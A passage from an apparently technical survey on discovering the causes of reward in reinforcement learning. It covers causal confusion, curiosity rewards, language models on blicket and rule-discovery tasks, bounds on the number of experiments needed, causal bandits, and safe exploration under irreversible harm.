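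In the two-lamp example, an algorithm could satisfy this guarantee and still have the wrong causal graph. Choosing "short" earns a reward of 1 immediately. If the agent knows that no episode can earn more than 1, it has no reason to try the long route. It can act optimally forever while relying on the red lamp, and the mistake matters only if someone later closes the short route or changes the lamps. Lyle and colleagues found that causal confusion can lead to catastrophic failure even after mild changes in the environment.

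This need not contradict Schulte and Poupart's argument that causal models have the most to offer in offline learning, because their theorem covers only the effects of actions. An agent can know from A exactly what reward each action earns without knowing which lamp would still predict the reward in B.

Lyle and colleagues propose an exploration strategy that lets the agent test causal hypotheses by interacting with its environment. This strategy avoided causal confusion better than existing methods and generalized better on a range of tasks. Like Volodin and colleagues, they find that the policy that collects the data plays a central role.

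### Looking for uncertain arrows

A causal hypothesis can be hard to refute when the relation holds only in some situations. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. A single causal graph will be wrong some of the time whether it includes the arrow from pushing to opening or leaves it out.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, therefore have the agent learn several graphs and a rule for deciding which one applies in the current state. One network assigns the state to a category, such as "locked", without receiving any labels. Another network gives the probability of each possible arrow in that category. The agent's curiosity reward is the total uncertainty about the arrows:

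R = sum over all pairs i, j of H(probability of an arrow from i to j)

H is the Shannon entropy, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0.08 bits for 0.99. The agent therefore looks for states in which it is still uncertain which features affect which. It then sets a feature i to a new value and checks whether this makes the next value of another feature j more or less probable. Training raises the probability of the arrow from i to j if that value becomes more probable and lowers the arrow's probability if it becomes less probable.

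They tested this in a simulated system called Chemical, where the causal graph depends on the state. In one setting, with noise corrupting two of the features, the method predicted 63.2% of unfamiliar states correctly, compared with 57.8% for the best earlier method. Removing the training term based on the interventions lowered this to 58.2%, and removing the curiosity reward lowered it to 48.3%. But the results varied widely between the eight runs, with a standard deviation or standard error of 13.9 points for the full method. In some other settings, a version with one component missing did slightly better than the full method, so it isn't clear how much the agent's own experiments contributed to prediction.

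The gains in task reward were more consistent. When agents used the learned models to plan, the full method had the highest average reward in all seven settings. In a task with a robot arm and magnetic objects, its average was 3.19, compared with 2.85 for the next best method.

The method's graphs describe how the state changes, so a designer looking for the causes of reward would have to add reward as another variable. Its interventions set features such as "door open" directly, which is possible in a simulator but often not for an agent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that no sequence of interventions can reach some states, and they leave the consequences for future work.

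More generally, an intrinsic reward is itself a proxy for useful information, and an agent can maximize it without learning as much as it could. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, judge exploration by how well the agent's experience could substitute for the experience it would have had under other policies. They construct a simple environment in which four common kinds of intrinsic reward fail by this standard:

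- count-based rewards, which favor rarely visited states
- prediction-error rewards
- empowerment rewards, which favor states where the agent has more influence over what happens next
- information-gain rewards

In each case, a policy can earn the maximum intrinsic reward even when another policy would learn at least as much in every respect and more in some. Viteri and colleagues also give conditions under which existing rewards do lead to the best exploration, and construct an objective that is always higher for strictly better exploration. Their result means that a high curiosity score is weak evidence that an agent has run the right experiments, but it doesn't show that curiosity usually fails.

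### Language models as experimenters

A language model doesn't need an intrinsic reward to start experimenting, because someone can ask it to. Researchers have mostly used the *blicket* task from developmental psychology to study whether models choose informative experiments. In this task, a machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it, and the model has to find the blickets by trying combinations of objects. Any one blicket is enough under the *disjunctive* rule, while the *conjunctive* rule requires all the blickets to be on the machine together.

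This task is a small version of the problem of finding the causes of reward. The light corresponds to the reward, and the blickets are its direct causes under either rule. The task is easier than CoinRun because the experimenter can put each object on the machine separately. Even so, according to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), earlier reinforcement learning agents could learn causal structures that appeared in training but couldn't generalize to new ones.

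With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two rules, so 32 hypotheses. The information gained from a test is

gain = log2(number of hypotheses before / number after)

Suppose the experimenter first tests one object. Ten of the hypotheses predict a light: the eight disjunctive ones in which this object is a blicket, and the two conjunctive ones in which it is the only blicket or there are none. (A rule that requires all the blickets is satisfied if there are none.) If the light comes on, the experimenter gains log2(32/10), or 1.68 bits. If it stays off, the gain is log2(32/22), or 0.54 bits. The average gain is 0.90 bits. If the experimenter first tests two objects together, 16 hypotheses predict a light, so the gain is exactly 1 bit either way. Starting with two objects is therefore slightly better than starting with one, although testing one at a time may seem more scientific.

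In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language models a text version of the blicket task with four or eight objects, two of them blickets, and up to 32 moves. For comparison, they wrote a program that always makes the move with the highest expected information gain, and it identified the blickets every time. The language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the conjunctive rule than under the disjunctive one. The program needed about the same number of moves under both rules, so the conjunctive rule wasn't inherently harder. Some models explored less efficiently than an agent moving objects at random.

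Poor experiments only partly explain the models' errors. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the data that their program had collected, every model improved under the conjunctive rule, but only one reached near-perfect accuracy. The models seem to have started with a strong preference for disjunctive explanations, as adults do, and kept it despite evidence against it.

The researchers reduced this bias without retraining. They prompted a model for many different hypotheses, discarded duplicates and treated the rest as equally likely. Then they instructed it to choose moves that would eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. With enough hypotheses, the models did as well under the conjunctive rule as under the disjunctive one. Volodin and colleagues tried to achieve something similar with rewards, but here the model works from an explicit list of hypotheses to eliminate.

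Newer models need less help. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let six language models and 102 adults choose their own tests. Two of the four objects were blickets, and an answer was correct only if it identified both the blickets and the rule.

| | Correct under the conjunctive rule | Correct under the disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
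| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. When it solved a conjunctive problem, it used an average of 10.4 tests, compared with 11.2 for adults who solved one. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers on conjunctive problems, but they define top performers as people with perfect scores, which no model could beat. The number of tests is a fairer comparison, and these people needed only 8.5. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so the failures of early 2025 are a poor guide to what current models can do with four objects. It is less clear how well GPT-5's result carries over to tasks with many more candidate causes.

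The same project tested whether people learn more from their own experiments than from watching someone else's. Under the conjunctive rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched another person's tests and results. A third group proposed tests but received the outcomes of another person's tests, and only 12% succeeded. The mismatch between the tests they proposed and the outcomes they received may partly explain their poor performance, but it still suggests that planning experiments has little value without seeing how those experiments turn out.

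*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at whether language models try to refute their own hypotheses. It adapted a 1960 psychology experiment in which people had to discover a hidden rule about three numbers. In the original, people were told that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule, which was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and get a yes, even though the guess was wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because the answer would be yes when their guess implied no.

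The models could propose a new triple and a new guess on each of 45 turns. They mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess, and models that did this less tended to find the rule more often. Among the six models that reasoned in writing before answering, two kinds of prompt raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. One told the model to construct a triple opposite to the last one in some respect. The other asked it to find two complementary rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. For models that answered directly, the second prompt often made results worse.

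Success also depends on skills other than looking for counterexamples. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on written reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, although it tried to refute its guesses much less often. A test that fits the current guess can also refute it if the true rule is narrower than the guess, because the answer may be no. The hidden rules in these experiments were generally broad, which made counterexamples especially useful.

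The habit of looking for counterexamples can carry over to other tasks. Jhaveri and colleagues trained models on examples of the behavior the prompts had produced, so that they no longer needed the prompts. These models also tried harder to refute their hypotheses in the blicket task and solved it more often, although they had been trained only on number rules.

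## How many experiments are needed

In the blicket task with four objects, the experimenter has to choose among 32 hypotheses. Most problems have many more. Three variables can form 25 causal graphs without cycles, and each further variable multiplies the possibilities. The number of experiments needed grows much more slowly. That number depends on whether the experimenter wants the whole causal graph or only the direct causes of reward, and on how many features one experiment can change.

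### Finding the whole causal graph

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) counts the experiments needed to find every causal arrow among N variables, one of which could be the reward. An experiment here means randomizing a chosen set of variables independently and collecting enough data to know exactly which variables depend on which. Observing the system without randomizing anything also counts as an experiment.

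| Variables randomized in one experiment | Experiments | With N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| One | N − 1 | 15 |
| Any number | log2(N) + 1 | 5 |
| At most k, where k is less than N/2 | (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log2(k) | 7 for k = 4 |

If N isn't a power of 2, log2(N) in the second row rounds down. A fractional result in the third row rounds up.

The logarithm comes from thinking about pairs of variables. For a pair A and B, an experiment can do one of three things:

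- If it randomizes only A, it reveals any arrow from A to B. But it can't distinguish an arrow from B to A from no arrow at all, because randomizing A cuts the arrows into it.
- If it randomizes neither, it shows whether there is an arrow between them, but usually not which way the arrow points.
- If it randomizes both, it reveals nothing about whether either causes the other.

To settle every pair of variables in the worst case, each pair therefore needs one experiment that randomizes exactly one of the two variables and another that randomizes either neither or only the other one.

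Eberhardt and colleagues meet the first requirement by repeatedly halving the variables. With 16 variables, an equivalent method is to number them from 0 to 15 in binary, from 0000 to 1111. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, the second does the same for the second digit, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one of the four experiments randomizes exactly one of them. A fifth experiment that randomizes nothing meets the rest of the requirements, and is needed only because the first four all randomize variable 1111. With 15 variables, the experimenter could leave that number out and stop after four experiments.

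If an experiment can randomize at most four variables, the formula corresponds to splitting the 16 variables into four groups of four. Randomizing three of the groups in turn takes three experiments and covers every pair that spans two groups. Each group then has to be halved twice. Two groups can share an experiment, so the halving takes four more experiments, for a total of seven.

Eberhardt and colleagues say that seven experiments are also necessary in the worst case, but six are enough under their own rules about pairs. The experimenter never randomizes one variable, and randomizes six others once each, in different experiments. The experimenter randomizes each of the other nine twice, in one of the first three experiments and one of the last three, using a different combination for each variable. Each experiment then randomizes four variables. For every pair, at least one experiment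 randomizes exactly one of the two variables, and at least two randomize neither. The formula for limited experiments is therefore better read as a number that is always enough than as the exact minimum.

Randomizing a single variable can't by itself distinguish direct from indirect effects. Eberhardt and colleagues can still find the whole graph by randomizing one variable at a time, because they also check whether a dependence remains after conditioning on other variables. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* avoids such checks, so it needs more experimental work. Its algorithm first intervenes on each of the n variables separately, which shows which variables affect which others but not whether the effects are direct. It then tests each possible arrow while holding the target's other suspected parents fixed, which can mean intervening on as many as n − 1 variables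 at once.

### The assumptions behind these counts

The results of Eberhardt and colleagues assume that no hidden variable causes two of the observed ones, that no variable causes itself, even indirectly, and that the data aren't a biased sample. Someone who looked only at CoinRun levels where the character survived would violate the last assumption. If some levels follow different causal rules from the others, that difference acts as a hidden variable. The results also assume perfect statistical tests, so they give the number of different experiments needed, not the number of trials in each.

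Hidden variables may not raise the number of experiments by much. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that even with hidden variables, N experiments on single variables are always enough, as are 2 × log2(N) experiments on many variables at once. For 16 variables, that would be 16 single-variable experiments or 8 multi-variable ones. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) supports the first number. It proves that with hidden variables and selection, intervening on each of the N variables separately is enough to identify the kind of graph it defines for such systems, and that N − 1 interventions are sometimes too few.

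All these counts are for the hardest graphs, which have an arrow between every pair of variables. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies typical graphs instead, with interventions on a random selection of variables. When any two variables have a fixed chance of being linked, the expected share of arrows that end up pointing the wrong way falls in proportion to 1/N. In sparser graphs, the paper's bound on this share doesn't shrink as N grows, but the share varies less from one graph to another. An experimenter who can accept a few mistakes may therefore be able to avoid intervening on many of the variables.

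### Searching for one direct cause of reward

A designer who wants to know what causes reward can ignore most of the arrows among the other features. Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning*, developed a randomized search that does this. The basic version assumes that at most one of the features is a direct cause of reward:

1. Start with every feature as a candidate, and choose one at random.
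2. Intervene on it, and see which other features change and whether the reward changes.
3. If the reward stays the same, discard the feature and every feature that changed with it. If one of those had been the direct cause, the reward would have changed too.
4. If the reward changes, keep only the candidates that changed with the feature and search among them. If none of them turns out to be the direct cause, the feature itself is.

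Konobeev and colleagues prove an exact formula for the average number of features the search has to intervene on:

average number = sum over all features X of 1 / |(A(P) △ A(X)) ∪ {X}|

P is the direct cause of reward. A(X) contains X and all its direct and indirect causes, and A(P) is defined the same way for P. △ gives the features that are in one set but not the other, and the vertical bars mean the number of these features after X is added.

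Each term is the probability that the search tests X. The denominator counts X and every feature whose testing would rule X out. If one of these other features affects P but not X, testing it changes the reward, and the search narrows to a set without X. If it affects X but not P, testing it leaves the reward unchanged, and the search discards X. The search therefore tests X only if X comes before all the others in a random order. If the denominator counts m features, X comes first with probability 1/m.

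Suppose eight features form a chain, each causing the next, and the last one causes the reward. The search always tests the last feature. It tests the seventh only if it chooses the seventh before the eighth, which has probability 1/2, and it tests the first with probability 1/8. The average is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8 ≈ 2.7

If the eight features are unconnected and one of them causes the reward, the search always tests the cause and tests each of the other seven with probability 1/2. It therefore needs 1 + 7/2 = 4.5 tests on average, the same as trying features in a random order until one works. The search can't do better here because testing one feature gives no information about the others.

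The number can be higher still. If the direct cause of reward also has seven separate effects, the search always has to test all eight features. Intervening on the cause changes the reward and all seven effects, and the reward might be responding to any of those effects, so the search has to rule them out one by one.

In general, the average number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of features when the features form long chains or random graphs with enough arrows. In branching trees, it grows almost in proportion to the number of features. Konobeev and colleagues prove that no other method using atomic interventions can do better on average if it must work for any labeling of the features.

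This efficiency depends on detecting every downstream change. If intervening on a feature changes the reward but its effect on the true cause is too small to detect, the search will drop the true cause and may settle on something upstream of it. Like most methods in this section, the search also assumes there are no hidden common causes.

### Keeping the sets of features that stay stable

*Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (Gamella and Heinze-Deml, 2020) chooses experiments without having to track how the other features respond. It extends the method of Peters and colleagues, which tests, for every subset of the features, whether the distribution of the target given that subset is the same in every experiment. The full set of direct causes passes this test as long as no experiment interferes with the target itself. The method returns only the features common to all the subsets that pass.

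In this example, the maze with keys and chests also has a lamp. Having more keys leads the agent to open more chests, which increases the reward, and the reward usually lights the lamp. There is some noise at each step. The three features (keys, opened chests and lamp) have eight subsets, including the empty one. Before any experiment, none of the eight has been ruled out, and no feature is in all eight.

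If the experimenter randomizes the number of keys, the two subsets that contain neither keys nor chests fail because they don't account for the change in reward. The other six still have no feature in common. Randomizing the number of opened chests then eliminates every subset without chests. Four remain: chests alone, chests and keys, chests and the lamp, and all three. Only chests appear in all four, so the method correctly returns chests as the direct cause. If the experimenter had started with the chests, one intervention would have been enough.

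The skill is therefore in choosing direct causes early, before knowing which features they are. Gamella and Heinze-Deml suggest three rules, which an experimenter can combine:

- Intervene only on features that help predict the target when all the other features are known.
- If intervening on a feature leaves the target's distribution unchanged, don't choose that feature again, because it isn't a cause of the target.
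- Skip any feature that appears in fewer than half of the surviving subsets. Adding a direct or indirect cause to a stable subset leaves it stable, so each stable subset without that cause has a partner that includes it.

With unlimited data from simulated systems of 15 variables, combining the first and third rules found the direct causes in the fewest interventions. With limited data from systems of 12 variables, the second rule was the most consistent. The first rule gave good early results, but when the initial prediction model missed a direct cause, the search kept repeating uninformative experiments. Choosing experiments at random was slower at first but the most robust when the number of experiments was unlimited.

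The method also controls the probability of identifying any false cause, but as a result it often identifies no causes in the first few rounds. Gamella and Heinze-Deml compared it with a Bayesian method, which found more of the causes early on but also identified more false ones and never quite reached the right answer on average. Another advantage for reinforcement learning is that the method works without knowledge of which features an experiment changed. If moving the coin accidentally alters the lighting, the result is still valid. The main practical problem is computation, because 20 features have 1,048,576 subsets.

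### Testing only the arrows that matter

Some researchers study a related problem, finding the directions of a chosen set of arrows in a causal graph. Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs*, assume that recorded data have already revealed which variables have an arrow between them, so experiments only have to find which way the arrows point. When the true graph is known and the goal is only to confirm the directions of the chosen arrows, their algorithm efficiently computes the smallest set of interventions needed.

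Searching for chosen arrows without knowing the graph can take far more interventions than confirming them. Choo and Shiragur construct graphs in which one intervention would confirm all the chosen arrows, but any search needs as many interventions as there are variables in the arrows' *vertex cover*, the smallest set of variables that includes at least one end of every arrow. Five arrows with no variables in common, for example, have a vertex cover of five variables. Choo and Shiragur found this surprising because a search for the whole graph can stay within a logarithmic factor of the number of interventions needed to confirm it.

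The worst case assumes an adversary who can choose the directions of the unknown arrows after seeing each intervention, so better performance may be possible in other conditions. The algorithm in *Meek Separators and Their Applications in Targeted Causal Discovery* (2023) gets within a logarithmic factor of the optimal number of interventions. It chooses interventions that split the undecided arrows into small, separate groups.

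The causes of reward are a special case. Every arrow of interest has the reward at one end, so the vertex cover is just the reward. In a simulator, the designer could replace the reward with random numbers and see which of the features linked to it respond. Those that respond are effects, such as the lamp, and the rest are direct causes. If the designer already knows that the reward affects none of the features, no experiment is needed under these assumptions.

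This conclusion depends on being able to tell from recorded data which features are directly linked to reward, and that isn't possible with data from the CoinRun training levels. Misleading correlates of reward cause the most trouble when recorded data can't identify those features, so a designer should expect to need experiments.

### Several causes acting together

When reward has several direct causes, Konobeev and colleagues search for them one at a time, starting with the one furthest downstream. In later searches, they hold the causes already found at fixed values, so that anything else that changes the reward must do so without acting through them. They may have to repeat each test for every combination of those values, which means eight combinations for three known causes with two values each. The number of features to test grows modestly, but the number of trials doubles with each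 new two-valued cause.

Finding out how to get the reward can be even harder. *Additive Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph* (Malek, Aglietti and Chiappa, 2023) considers a reward that has the same average for every combination of its causes' values except one, where it is slightly higher. Trying any other combination gives no hint about which one is best. Any method therefore needs a number of samples at least proportional to the number of combinations, which is 1,024 for ten causes with two values each and about a million for twenty.

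The problem becomes manageable if the causes contribute to the reward separately:

reward = f1(X1) + f2(X2) + … + fp(Xp) + noise

The experimenter then only has to learn how much each value of each cause contributes. For ten causes with two values each, that is 20 contributions instead of 1,024 combinations. De Haan and colleagues made a similar assumption when they used one weight per feature to search through the 2^n subsets of n features.

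Malek and colleagues use this assumption in an algorithm that sets every feature in every trial. Setting all the features cuts the arrows between them, so the algorithm doesn't need the graph. In each round, it tries the remaining values of each feature equally often and estimates their contributions by regression. It then drops the values that are clearly worse than the best one for the same feature and estimates the rest more precisely in the next round.

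In simulations with up to 30 features, this algorithm needed far fewer samples than one that first identified the direct causes and then looked for their best values. It came close to a version that knew the direct causes in advance. Showing that a feature has no effect takes a lot of data, so finding the best settings can take less data than finding out which features matter. The best settings are enough for someone who will use them in the same environment, but someone who wants to predict what happens in a new environment still needs to know which features matter. Running fewer experiments is also a different goal from losing less reward while running them. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) argues against learning the graph at all when the goal is to limit that loss.

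These results depend heavily on the additive assumption. When Malek and colleagues added terms that multiplied two, three or four causes together, performance was very sensitive to them. The method that began by identifying the causes suffered most, because missing a cause led to a large error in the final choice.

### When changing one feature reveals nothing

In the simplest interaction, a reward arrives only when two lamps are both lit. An experimenter who starts each trial with every feature at zero and changes only one will never see a reward, however many trials they run. Both lamps are direct causes, but neither has any effect while the other is off.

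Starting with both lamps lit solves this problem, because switching off either one removes the reward. But it fails in the earlier example, where either lamp was enough. An experimenter who doesn't know the rule could try both starting points. They could also start with everything off and switch on two features at a time, but with 20 features there are 190 pairs to test, and 1,140 groups of three.

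Randomizing the other features works for both rules. If each lamp is lit half the time and the reward requires both, lighting one lamp raises the probability of reward from 0 to 1/2. If either lamp is enough, lighting one raises it from 1/2 to 1. But the effect shrinks as more features have to act together. If the reward requires m lamps, lighting one of them raises the probability by 1/2^(m−1), which is 1/16 for five lamps and 1/512 for ten.

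Randomization can also hide a cause if the experimenter looks only at averages. If the reward arrives when exactly one of two lamps is lit, lighting the first lamp produces the reward when the second is off and prevents it when the second is on, so the average effect is zero. Changing a single lamp from any fixed starting point would reveal the effect immediately, as would comparing all four combinations in the randomized data.

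The exponential lower bound is less discouraging for a designer who already has a rewarded example, because the hard part of Malek and colleagues' problem is finding the one good combination. Starting from a successful CoinRun level, a designer can change one feature at a time and see which changes stop the reward. For 20 features, this takes 20 changes, no matter how many of the features must act together to produce the reward. This method can miss a cause if another cause can produce the reward without it, so it works best alongside some randomized trials.

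### Small effects and features that have to be learned

The number of trials in each experiment depends mainly on the size of the effect. Malek and colleagues give a formula for measuring the average reward under each setting to within ε/2:

trials per setting = (8σ² / ε²) × ln(2KM / δ)

K is the number of features, M is the number of values each can take, σ measures the noise in the reward, and δ is the allowed probability that at least one measurement misses its target. Halving ε quadruples the number of trials, while doubling the number of features adds only a little because K is inside the logarithm. The guarantee of Konobeev and colleagues also scales inversely with the square of the effect.

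These methods all take the features as given. An agent that sees only pixels must first learn which features the images contain, but it may not need to know them perfectly. *Reward-oriented Causal Representation Learning* (Yan, Acartürk and Tajer, 2025) therefore learns the underlying variables only in as much detail as is needed to find the best intervention. For example, if wall color and sky color never affect the reward, the agent may not need to tell them apart.

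The lost reward still rises with the number of underlying variables and the number of observed values. In Yan and colleagues' upper bound, the leading term grows with the cube root of each, so eight times as many observed values would double it, all else equal. Their lower bound contains the same two factors, which suggests that a better algorithm couldn't avoid this growth. The results apply only to linear models, which usually don't describe ordinary images.

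### A designer with 20 candidate features

Suppose a designer lists 20 features with two settings each, and every episode earns a reward of 0 or 1. Finding the whole graph, with the reward as a twenty-first variable, takes 20 experiments if each randomizes one feature and 5 if each can randomize any number. If each can randomize at most four, the formula gives 10, although a design like the one for 16 variables needs only 8.

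If the reward has a single direct cause, the randomized search needs an average of 3.6 interventions when the features form a chain that ends in that cause, 10.5 when they are unconnected, and 20 when the cause has 19 separate effects. The number of different experiments is manageable in each case, and the number of episodes is more likely to be the obstacle.

To estimate that number, suppose the designer wants to detect any feature that changes the probability of reward by at least 0.2. Measuring every average to within 0.05 is enough, because two measurements of the same average can then differ by at most 0.1. A reward of 0 or 1 has σ of at most 1/2. With δ = 0.05, Malek and colleagues' formula gives

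(8 × 0.25 / 0.1²) × ln(2 × 20 × 2 / 0.05) ≈ 1,476 episodes per setting

Changing one feature at a time from a fixed starting point requires 21 settings, or about 31,000 episodes. If the designer randomizes all 20 features independently in every episode, each feature takes each of its two values in about half of the episodes. About 3,000 episodes are then enough to provide 1,476 for each value of every feature, because the designer can use the same episodes for all 20 comparisons. These figures are conservative because the formula guarantees that all the measurements are accurate at once, but the roughly tenfold saving should remain with a less strict guarantee.

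The randomized episodes also provide evidence about interactions. Each combination of two features occurs in about 740 of them, which is enough to notice a strong effect that depends on a pair. But if the reward requires five features together, each feature changes the average reward by only 1/16, and detecting this would take about 30,000 episodes. Starting from a successful episode and changing the features one at a time would take far fewer episodes.

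The number of episodes needed also depends on the agent's skill, because the designer learns about the reward only through what the agent does. If the agent earns a reward in 10% of episodes, no change to the environment can lower that probability by more than 0.1. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 12,000 episodes, four times as many as detecting an effect of 0.2. A more capable agent, or a simulator that can place the agent in a chosen state, would reduce this number.

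Randomizing all 20 features also requires a way to change each one separately. If two always change together, it makes sense to treat them as one feature at first and look for a way to separate them only if their combined effect matters.

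## What the experiments cost and whether they are safe to perform

Running 3,000 randomized episodes in a computer game has few consequences. An agent doing a real task may lose reward each time it tries an inferior action, but it can make up for this by doing better later. It may also cause harm that no later success can undo. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call irreparable errors catastrophes. They point out that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterward.

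Some of the methods described so far make sense only where errors are recoverable. Trial runs deliberately include bad candidate policies, and an adversary searches for the levels the agent handles worst. The resulting failures could kill someone on a real road, whereas in a simulator they waste a few episodes.

Regret doesn't always reflect this difference. Some definitions compare the agent's actions with the best actions available in the states it has reached. If the agent ends up where every action earns almost nothing, it accumulates no further regret, and Plaut and colleagues note that such definitions would count it as successful.

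### Losing reward to learn its causes

Even when every error is recoverable, an agent may get more reward by never learning what causes it. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* proves this by constructing an environment in which taking the rewarding action prevents the agent from identifying the causes.

A small version has eight switches, all off by default. Turning on switches 1, 2 and 3 together also turns on the other five. The reward averages 1 when three particular switches are all on and 0 otherwise, with noise of standard deviation 1. The agent can set three switches in each round. It knows that three switches matter, but not which three.

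If the agent turns on switches 1, 2 and 3, all eight come on, and it earns an average reward of 1 whichever three matter. It learns nothing from this, because all 56 possible sets of three predict the same reward. To test whether switches 2, 5 and 7 are the causes, it has to turn on only those three. If the causes are 1, 2 and 3, this test earns an average of 0, as does a test of any other incorrect set. The agent therefore gives up an average reward of 1 on each of these tests.

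The number of tests depends on how sure the agent wants to be. By a standard inequality, if the agent tests one alternative set N times, its probabilities of error under the two hypotheses add up to at least ½ × exp(−N/2). To keep both below δ, it therefore needs

N ≥ 2 × ln(1 / 4δ)

For δ = 1%, this is about 6.4 tests on average for each of the 55 alternatives, or a total loss of at least 354.

The paper's theorem concerns an agent whose probability of error falls as fast as exp(−T^a) over T rounds. Substituting this for δ makes N grow in proportion to T^a, so the lost reward grows at least that fast. An agent that tries every action equally often achieves a = 1. Any agent that matches its accuracy loses reward in proportion to T, so it gives up a fixed share of the reward forever.

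A designer who accepts a 1% chance of error can stop testing after a fixed number of rounds, however long the agent runs afterward. The amount of testing grows only if the acceptable chance of error keeps shrinking.

But the agent gains nothing from the tests to make up for even a fixed loss, because it will keep turning on switches 1, 2 and 3 whatever the results. An agent that only maximizes reward may therefore have no reason to find the causes. This becomes a problem if the causes are switches 2, 5 and 7 and somebody later disconnects the switches from one another, because the agent's usual action then stops working and the agent cannot tell why.

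The construction is extreme because the other five switches follow the first three perfectly. Suppose instead that every feature takes each of its values with a probability of at least ε, whatever the values of its causes. An agent that runs for much longer than 1/ε rounds will then see exceptions to this pattern while it earns its usual reward. For example, if the average reward is unchanged in the rounds when switch 7 stays off, that switch isn't a cause. The paper suggests that the conflict would be weaker under such conditions but doesn't calculate by how much.

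The same paper proposes algorithms that don't try to identify the causes. The simplest selects interventions at random, then uses a standard method that repeatedly tries whichever of them could plausibly have the highest reward. This works because many interventions set the causes to their best values. One experiment had eight features with three values each, and only one feature caused reward. An intervention on three random features sets that cause to its best value with probability 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8. The paper's formula gives a sample size of 37, out of 1,512 possible interventions on three features, and a random sample of that size includes a good one more than 99% of the time.

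Over 10,000 rounds, refined versions of these algorithms lost less than a twentieth as much reward as a version of Konobeev and colleagues' approach, which first identifies the cause. The comparison is a little unfair, because the search for the cause changes one feature at a time while the new algorithms could change three or six. But the theory also suggests that identifying the causes first is of little benefit. If the agent can set every feature in each round, knowing the causes in advance doesn't improve the rate at which its worst-case regret grows, apart from logarithmic factors.

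All of this assumes there are no hidden common causes and that the agent stays in the same environment. A designer who wants the agent to learn the causes of reward for use in other environments will probably have to give it a separate incentive to experiment, such as an intrinsic reward.

### Do informative experiments have to be dangerous?

One argument for thinking that agents can't safely discover the causes of their reward goes as follows:

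1. Experiments that reveal the causes of reward take place in states where a cause and its correlate come apart.
2. Those states are unfamiliar to the agent.
3. An agent can't predict harm in an unfamiliar state.
4. Therefore, an agent can't discover the causes of its reward without risking harm that it can't predict.

Suppose a self-driving car receives a penalty when it gets too close to the vehicle in front. In its training data, vehicles always show their brake lights when they slow down. We can't tell from this data whether the penalty comes from the closing gap or from failing to brake for the lights.

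Informative states aren't necessarily dangerous, though the premise about where the evidence lies is correct. The hypotheses can be distinguished when the vehicle in front slows down with broken brake lights, or when its driver rests a foot on the brake pedal without slowing down. Testing what happens if the car behind keeps going would be reckless in the first case but harmless in the second.

The car can't be sure beforehand which case is the harmless one, because the brake-light hypothesis predicts a penalty in the second. It can still look for a test with mild consequences under both hypotheses, such as driving at walking pace behind a padded target. Some informative states pose no danger at all, such as a CoinRun level in which an experimenter has moved the coin.

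If the correlation in training was perfect, any state that separates the cause of reward from its correlate is new to the agent. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will hit the people on its track unless someone diverts it onto another. A person who cares only about the number of deaths and a person who refuses to divert harm onto anyone will agree if the other track is empty or has more people on it than the current one. They disagree only in the rare situations where the current track has more people and the other track has some, so those are the situations that reveal which principle a person holds.

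However, unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, and a broken brake light changes only one detail of an otherwise ordinary scene. A situation that is new to the agent can also be familiar to others. Any experienced driver, for example, has followed a car with a broken brake light.

The weakest premise is that an agent can't predict harm in unfamiliar states, though it holds for an agent that can learn only by trying things. In the extreme case, which Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell in advance which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

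But a car on the road has much more information than this. It can predict from its speed and distance that it will hit a stopped truck, without knowing which feature of the collision causes the penalty. It could have learned how vehicles move from ordinary traffic without accidents. Its predictions may still fail on ice or in other conditions that change how vehicles move, so the premise is sometimes true in practice.

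The argument is therefore against unrestricted trial and error in the real world, not experiments in general. The alternatives researchers have developed all use knowledge from sources other than the agent's own accidents.

### Simulated trials and hypothetical questions

A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so a simulator is the obvious place to test whether the reward depends on the gap or the brake lights. But many tasks have no simulator, and even a good one may not include the right reward.

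Reddy and colleagues address both problems with a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It learns a model of the environment from recorded behavior and uses the model to generate hypothetical behavior. A person labels each step of this behavior as good, unsafe or neutral, and several reward models learn from the labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied with the reward models. An agent acts in the real environment only after this process ends, and it plans with the learned models.

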